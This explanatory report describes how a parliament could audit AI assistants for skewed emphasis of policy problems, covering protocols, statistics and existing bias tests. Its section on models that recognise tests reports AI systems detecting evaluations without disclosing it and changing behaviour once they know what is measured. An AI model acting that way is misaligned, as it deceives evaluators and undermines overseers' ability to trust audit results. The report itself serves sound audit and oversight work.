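Events can easily outweigh a moderate tilt in an assistant's selection. If a contamination scare raised the number of groundwater items from 10 to 30 out of 200, a neutral assistant would give the issue 15 percent of its places. An assistant that halved groundwater's weight would give it about 8 percent. If 30 percent of the adviser's reading came through that assistant, groundwater would still make up 13 percent of everything she read, more than twice its usual share. But fertiliser can seep into groundwater for years without a scare, and during those years the assistant's selection would matter more.

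## How to audit AI tools for influence on policymakers' attention

An AI assistant could leave an issue such as groundwater out of its answers for years without a policy adviser noticing. But an auditor can ask the assistant the same question hundreds of times, or give people different versions of it and compare the users' priorities. Audits can examine the tool's output, its users or the institution they work for.

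| Audit | What researchers vary | What they measure | What a clear result proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The question, the user's details or the tool | Which problems appear in the answers | What the tool emphasises, and what changes its emphasis |
| User | Which version of the tool each person gets | How important each person considers each problem | The tool's emphasis changes people's priorities |
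| Institutional | Which offices or weeks get each version | Questions, meetings and briefings | The tool changes what the institution does |

An output audit could show that an assistant rarely mentions damp homes, but not that this makes anyone care less about them. A user audit could show that advisers' priorities changed, but their ministers might still overrule them. An institutional audit comes closest to measuring effects on policy, but if it finds no difference, the trial may have been too small to detect one.

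### An output audit on housing

Suppose a parliament's library wants to know how an assistant answers the question "What are the main problems in housing policy?" It could proceed as follows:

1. Test the product that staff use, with their usual settings, and record the model version and date. If staff have web search switched on, the auditors should too.
2. Collect 20 wordings of the question from staff, including careless ones and indirect ones such as "give me five questions for the housing minister".
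3. Ask each wording with no personal details. Then change one thing at a time: the user works for the minister, the user works for the opposition, the user represents a rural area, the answer must fit in 50 words, or web search is off.
4. Ask each wording 20 times under each of these six conditions, always in a new conversation, and spread the requests over several days. This produces 2,400 answers.
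5. Agree on a list of ten housing problems before reading any answers. For each answer, record which problems appear, in what order and at what length.
6. Have an AI model label all the answers. Two people who don't know the conditions should independently label a random 200 to check it.

Realistic wording matters because small differences can change an answer. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) started with about 1.8 million opening messages that real users had sent to chatbots. They picked out requests for help with writing about political issues and replaced each issue with a blank, but kept the spelling mistakes, so one template has "poeem" for "poem". A library could make templates from its staff's old requests in the same way.

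Changing one detail at a time shows which detail made the difference. If the auditors told the tool both that the user worked in the minister's office and that the answer had a 50-word limit, they could not tell which detail had made it leave out damp.

Each condition has 400 answers. If damp appears in 50 percent of answers under one condition and 40 percent under another, the number of independent answers needed per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap is

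2.8² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² = 384

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and 0.84, for an 80 percent chance of detection. Answers to the same wording tend to resemble each other, so 400 answers provide somewhat less information than 400 independent ones would. Adding new wordings therefore improves precision more than repeating the same ones.

Ten problems and five changes give 50 comparisons, and two or three of them would pass the 5 percent threshold by chance. The library should name its main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as leads to retest.

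The last step includes a human check partly because AI labels can be slanted themselves. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content. Labelling housing problems is easier than judging ideology, but a model could still miss some problems more often than others. When Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan labelled their topics by political direction, they kept only the labels on which two different models agreed, then checked those by hand.

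### Emphasis compared with what?

The audit so far shows what the assistant emphasises, but an auditor needs a baseline to judge whether it mentions damp too little. The invented figures below show each problem's share of all mentions, for the assistant and for three possible baselines.

| Problem | Assistant | News | Public survey | Expert list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and rents | 40% | 35% | 50% | 30% |
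| Too little building | 30% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Homelessness | 15% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Unsafe buildings | 10% | 18% | 5% | 10% |
| Damp and disrepair | 5% | 2% | 10% | 15% |

The odds that a mention concerns damp are 2.6 times as high in the assistant's answers as in the news, but 0.3 times as high as in the expert list. The answers therefore overemphasize damp relative to the news and underemphasize it relative to the expert list.

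Every baseline has its own bias. News coverage follows events, so unsafe buildings will dominate it after a fire. People surveyed about problems tend to name those they have experienced, and their answers mix how important a problem is with how bad it currently is. An expert list depends on who counts as an expert, since a planner and the head of a homelessness charity would write different lists.

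Official statistics don't rank problems by themselves, though they look more objective. If a million homes are damp and 100,000 families live in temporary accommodation, someone has to decide which is worse.

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the audit. To measure influence, auditors need to estimate what staff would have read without the assistant, for example from the press cuttings, letters and briefings that reached the office in the months before staff began using it. To judge whether the assistant's emphasis is good, auditors have to decide what deserves attention. That is a political question, so a library that serves all parties should publish several baselines. It could then focus on problems that rank high in all of them but rarely appear in the assistant's answers.

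Auditors can make some comparisons without knowing how often a topic should appear. If damp appears in half the answers in March and a tenth in April, something has changed.

### Existing tests of political slant

Developers and academics already run large audits of AI outputs, but nearly all measure political slant. IssueBench, for example, contains 2.49 million prompts, made by inserting 212 issues, each in a neutral, positive and negative form, into 3,916 templates. Röttger and colleagues used 1,000 of the templates to test eight models in November 2024. With neutral phrasing, every model had a consistent stance on at least 70 percent of the issues.

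That figure includes issues on which a model was consistently neutral. According to the paper's detailed results, the models were consistently positive or negative on 43 to 52 percent of issues. Some of these were subjects such as domestic violence, where few people would want neutrality. The researchers had data on American voters for 20 issues, and the models were closer to Democrats on 17 of them. But the voters were volunteers on a political quiz site, the 20 issues may not be typical, and the models are now two years old.

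The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured the slant of AI models by asking people to judge their answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans of answers from 24 models on 30 topics. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning towards Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford's business school, people perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

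An instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant and is an easy remedy to test. But the researchers caution that people can see a political slant in factual information, so a perceived slant is not necessarily an error. Users also rarely notice omissions, so measuring perceived slant would probably miss them.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of the company's own models with about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics from five political angles each. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias. One of them, "asymmetric coverage", means emphasising one perspective or leaving others out where several are legitimate. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than earlier ones, whose worst average was 0.138. Asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common forms of bias.

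OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code, so if one response in a hundred were political, up to 1 percent of the political ones could be biased without exceeding that figure. The evaluation leaves out web search, which many policy questions would trigger. The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objects that the test is more about preventing ChatGPT from validating users' views than about seeking truth, and adds that OpenAI didn't specify who wrote the questions.

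Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as essays for and against a policy, and compares the help it provides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results from 1,350 such pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 on 96, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94, GPT-5 on 89 and Llama 4 on 66.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. On a subsample, GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness grades 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. The models may agree more because they apply the rules more consistently than people do, or because they make the same mistakes. They disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as balanced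 when one had politely avoided the request.

Anthropic's scores have since risen. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than its predecessor, and in October 2026 the company announced a score of 99 percent for Opus 5.5 and two smaller models. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that the pages it checked did not give the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that score. The site ran its own test on two of the models, using a grader from another company, and they were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. Thirty-six pairs are too few to confirm the 99 percent figure, since even a perfect score would be compatible with a true rate of about 90 percent.

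Developers have an interest in their models testing well. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Releasing the prompts and grading instructions, as Anthropic did, lets others check the results.

These tests have a more basic limitation for auditing attention, because their prompts usually name the issue. A model could write equally good essays for and against rent control but never mention damp when someone asks about housing problems. Anthropic acknowledges a related gap in its own test, which gives every topic equal weight, and says an ideal test might weight topics by public opinion or salience. To turn these tests into agenda audits, auditors would have to replace prompts like "argue for rent control" with open questions like "what should the housing committee look at next?"

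### User audits

To find out whether an AI tool's emphasis affects what policymakers consider important, researchers have to vary that emphasis between users. They could give half the advisers in a study an assistant that mentions damp whenever it is relevant to a housing question, and the other half one that mentions it only when asked. Both should give accurate answers. Participants would agree beforehand to use assistants that differ in emphasis, and would learn the details at the end.

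Before they start using the tool, participants rate the importance of about ten housing problems from 0 to 10, then divide ten imaginary briefing slots among the problems. The slots make participants prioritize, because they could otherwise rate every problem highly. Asking about ten problems also helps to hide which one the study concerns. Participants answer again after four weeks of use. They answer a third time a month after the versions of the tool become identical, to show how much of any change lasts.

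The researchers should also record how often participants ask about housing. In the eight-week experiment with covert arguments, 40 percent of the group never saw the treatment. The researchers would learn little about the effect of the assistant's lists from an adviser who used it only to correct grammar.

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × 2.8² / d²

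where d is the effect in SDs. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD with an 80 percent chance of success takes 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or 392 people per group. A parliament with 650 members, split in half, has only 325 per group. Solving the formula for d gives 0.22 SD, so that is the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect even if every member took part.

Repeated measurements help because they remove some of the lasting differences between people. An adviser who has always cared about damp will rate it highly both before and after the trial, and researchers can subtract much of that difference. With one rating beforehand and m ratings afterwards, the required number of people is multiplied by

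(1 + (m − 1)r) / m − r²

where r is the correlation between any two of a person's ratings. If r is 0.7, the results are:

| Ratings per person | Multiplier | People per group to detect 0.2 SD | Smallest effect detectable with 325 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after | 1 | 392 | 0.22 SD |
| One before, one after | 0.51 | 200 | 0.16 SD |
| One before, four after | 0.285 | 112 | 0.12 SD |

The last row assumes that the effect is the same at all four later ratings. If it fades, averaging them will understate its peak.

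Full participation by members of parliament is unrealistic. The Swiss experiment on news reports had 50 members. If 150 of 650 members joined a trial, with 75 in each group and five ratings per member, it could detect an effect of about 0.24 standard deviations. Including staff would help by enlarging the sample.

Contact between participants makes a trial's effect harder to detect. If advisers with the ordinary version pick up a quarter of the effect from colleagues whose version mentions damp more often, the measured gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.15 SD, and the number of advisers needed rises from 392 to 697 per group.

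Randomising whole offices keeps close colleagues on the same version, but people in one office tend to think alike, so each additional person adds less information. With five people per office and a correlation of 0.2 between colleagues' ratings, the required number is 392 × (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 706 people in 141 offices per group. In this example, randomising offices increases the required sample about as much as the contact it prevents would, and staff in different offices of the same party would still talk to each other.

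Even a well-run trial could miss some of the effects estimated in the previous section. The middle case for unintended emphasis raised an issue's importance by 0.05 points on a ten-point scale. If ratings have an SD of 2, that is 0.025 SD, and detecting it would take about 25,000 people per group with one rating each, or about 7,000 with five ratings each. No parliament has even 7,000 members. The high case for deliberate emphasis was 0.67 points, or about 0.33 SD, which a trial in a parliament could detect.

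A user audit in a single parliament can therefore detect only large effects. To detect small ones, researchers would need to pool trials from many legislatures or study civil servants, who are far more numerous. Where neither is possible, they have to rely mostly on output audits, combined with experiments that measure how strongly the public responds to emphasis.

### Institutional audits

A parliament that introduces an AI assistant often can't train everyone at once. It could draw lots to decide which offices get the assistant first, then compare them with the offices still waiting. This is fair and cheap, but it tests the effect of the whole tool, including any time it saves, not just the effect of which problems it emphasizes. To isolate the effect of emphasis, the parliament could give every office the assistant but set it to list five problems in some offices and fifteen in others.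 Both settings are defensible, and comparing the two groups would show whether shorter lists narrow what offices work on.

Researchers would then track what each office does, using coders who don't know which setting the office had. Written questions are easy to count, but a chatbot can now draft them in seconds. Meetings are better evidence of attention because they take a member's time. Internal briefings show which issues staff raise with the member. Few offices would hand them over, but an office could report only the subject of each one.

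If all the offices share one system, the parliament can randomise by week. Suppose members normally ask ten written questions a week about damp, and the parliament switches on the longer list in 20 of 40 sitting weeks, chosen at random. If the list has no effect, the expected total is 200 questions in each set of 20 weeks. If questions arrive independently, the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of √(200 + 200), or 20. The trial could therefore reliably detect a difference of about 2.8 × 20, or 56 questions, which is a 28 percent increase.

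Actual counts vary more than this, because one bad inspection report can prompt a dozen questions. Effects can also carry over. If an adviser reads about damp in a week with long lists and drafts a question the following week, the question counts toward the wrong setting. Switching every month and ignoring the first week after each switch would reduce this problem but leave fewer comparisons.

The office should be able to see that a trial is under way, and the parliament should publish the trial afterwards. A secret experiment on what elected politicians pay attention to would be hard to distinguish from the manipulation it was meant to investigate.

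### Private answers and changing models

Auditors can't see most of what policymakers ask, and generic test questions may not represent it. In the Norwegian study, chatbots emphasised different issues once a question included personal details. An adviser may also give the chatbot a draft bill and correspondence, which generic questions leave out.

Auditors may not need to read the AI tool's answers. Software on a policymaker's office computers could label which problems each answer mentions, delete the text and send auditors only weekly totals, leaving out any total below ten. Researchers studying Google have already used a similar tool, a browser extension that saved volunteers' results pages. Offices that refuse this could run a standard set of questions from their own accounts and report how many answers mention each problem.

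Models also change, sometimes without notice. A weekly check of 100 answers (five wordings asked 20 times each) can reliably detect a change of about 20 percentage points in how often a common problem appears. That would catch a blunt edit like the one that made Grok bring up South Africa. Comparing all the answers from the four weeks before an update with those from the four weeks after can detect a change of about 10 points.

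An update during a user audit affects both groups, so the comparison remains fair, but the result combines the effects of two versions of the model. A parliament that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can avoid this by keeping the same version until the audit ends. Others can ask for contracts that require notice of updates.

### Models that recognise tests

A model might behave differently when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

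Models don't always disclose that they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites earlier testing by the institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Auditors therefore can't rely on searching answers for phrases such as "this looks like a test". The evaluator Apollo Research (2026) argues that the ability to recognize tests makes evaluations weaker evidence, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding it.

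A model can recognise that it is being tested without changing its answer. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) applies this distinction to Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts, a judge linked internal signs of test recognition to a specific choice the model made, but Anthropic gave little indication of the direction in which those choices shifted, or how far.

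Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested at OpenAI whether knowing that an evaluation is happening affects agents differently from knowing what it measures. The agents ran into warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation measured did, and naming the right objective moved the rate substantially in the opposite direction from naming the wrong one. All six models also did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, so models don't always look better when tested.

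These studies concern safety, and nobody has shown that a model changes its list of housing problems when the prompt looks like an audit. Asking a model "What are the main problems in housing policy?" is also much more ordinary than giving it a simulated chance to break out of a restricted system. A set of mirrored political essays is easier to recognise as a test, and a developer could train a model to do well on a published set.

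Auditors should still avoid revealing what they are measuring. They can use questions that staff have already asked, place them among unrelated tasks and write new ones for each round. The best check is to compare the audit's answers with the totals from real offices. If damp appears in 12 percent of audit answers and 30 percent of real answers to similar questions, the audit is not measuring what staff see, possibly because the tool detected the test.

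### Access and law

An outsider can run an output audit with an ordinary account. An auditor needs the company's cooperation or a legal right of access to see the answers real users receive, the tool's hidden instructions or the company's internal experiments.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers the right to request internal data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission. Researchers can use the data to study systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. The companies must also assess and reduce these risks and pay for a yearly independent audit. A study of which public problems a service makes prominent could plausibly qualify as research on civic discourse, though the law does not mention agenda-setting.

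The act covers AI summaries in Google Search and Bing because both are designated services. In 2024, the Commission asked their providers about the risks of generative AI. A standalone chatbot has the same duties only if the Commission designates it too. The law defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. A chatbot that searches the live web fits this definition much better than one that answers only from its training. A private assistant that a parliament runs for its own staff would almost certainly not be covered, so the parliament should require access to data in its contract.

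American rules work through government purchasing. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models bought by federal agencies to seek truth and be ideologically neutral. Hall, who worked on the perceived-slant study, objected in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration's effort offered no guidance on how to measure ideological bias or avoid censorship. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to obtain documentation about a model and a way for users to report bad output.

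A tool could satisfy these rules and still neglect a problem that neither party talks about. The order also doesn't cover Congress, only executive agencies. Purchasing rules are still useful, because an agency can ask for the results of an agenda audit before it signs a contract.

Some outside assessors gained deeper access in 2026 through voluntary agreements. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

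Assessors with this kind of access could compare the answers real users receive with those in a public audit, or check whether anyone had edited the instructions on a political subject. But these organisations mainly work on safety and how models function internally. Unless an agreement's scope includes political emphasis, an assessor may have the access needed to answer a parliament's question but no mandate to investigate it.

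### A minimum audit for a parliament

A parliamentary library could start an audit without special access. It would choose the two assistants that staff use most and three policy areas, such as housing, water and one rarely in the news. Running the 2,400-answer protocol for each combination would produce 14,400 answers, which software can collect in a few days. Two librarians would each check 200 answers per policy area, which would take each of them about 20 hours at two minutes per answer.

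The library would publish the questions, the answers and at least three baselines, including one drawn from its own recent briefings. It would then repeat a smaller set of questions every week and rerun the full protocol after a major update.

A parliament should also find out how often staff let AI choose what they look at, since no parliament has published that figure. A hundred volunteers could keep a tally for two weeks, marking each use as asking what matters, sorting, summarising, drafting or polishing. They would not have to reveal what they asked. If almost nobody asks what matters or uses AI to sort mail, bias in how AI ranks issues or mail is a minor concern. If many do, the parliament has a reason to pay for a user audit and can use the tallies to plan it.

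The library should decide in advance what would count as a problem. It might act if an issue ranks in the top five of every baseline but appears in fewer than one in ten of the assistant's answers. Its first response could simply be to add a paragraph on damp to its own housing briefing, which members receive whether or not they use the assistant.
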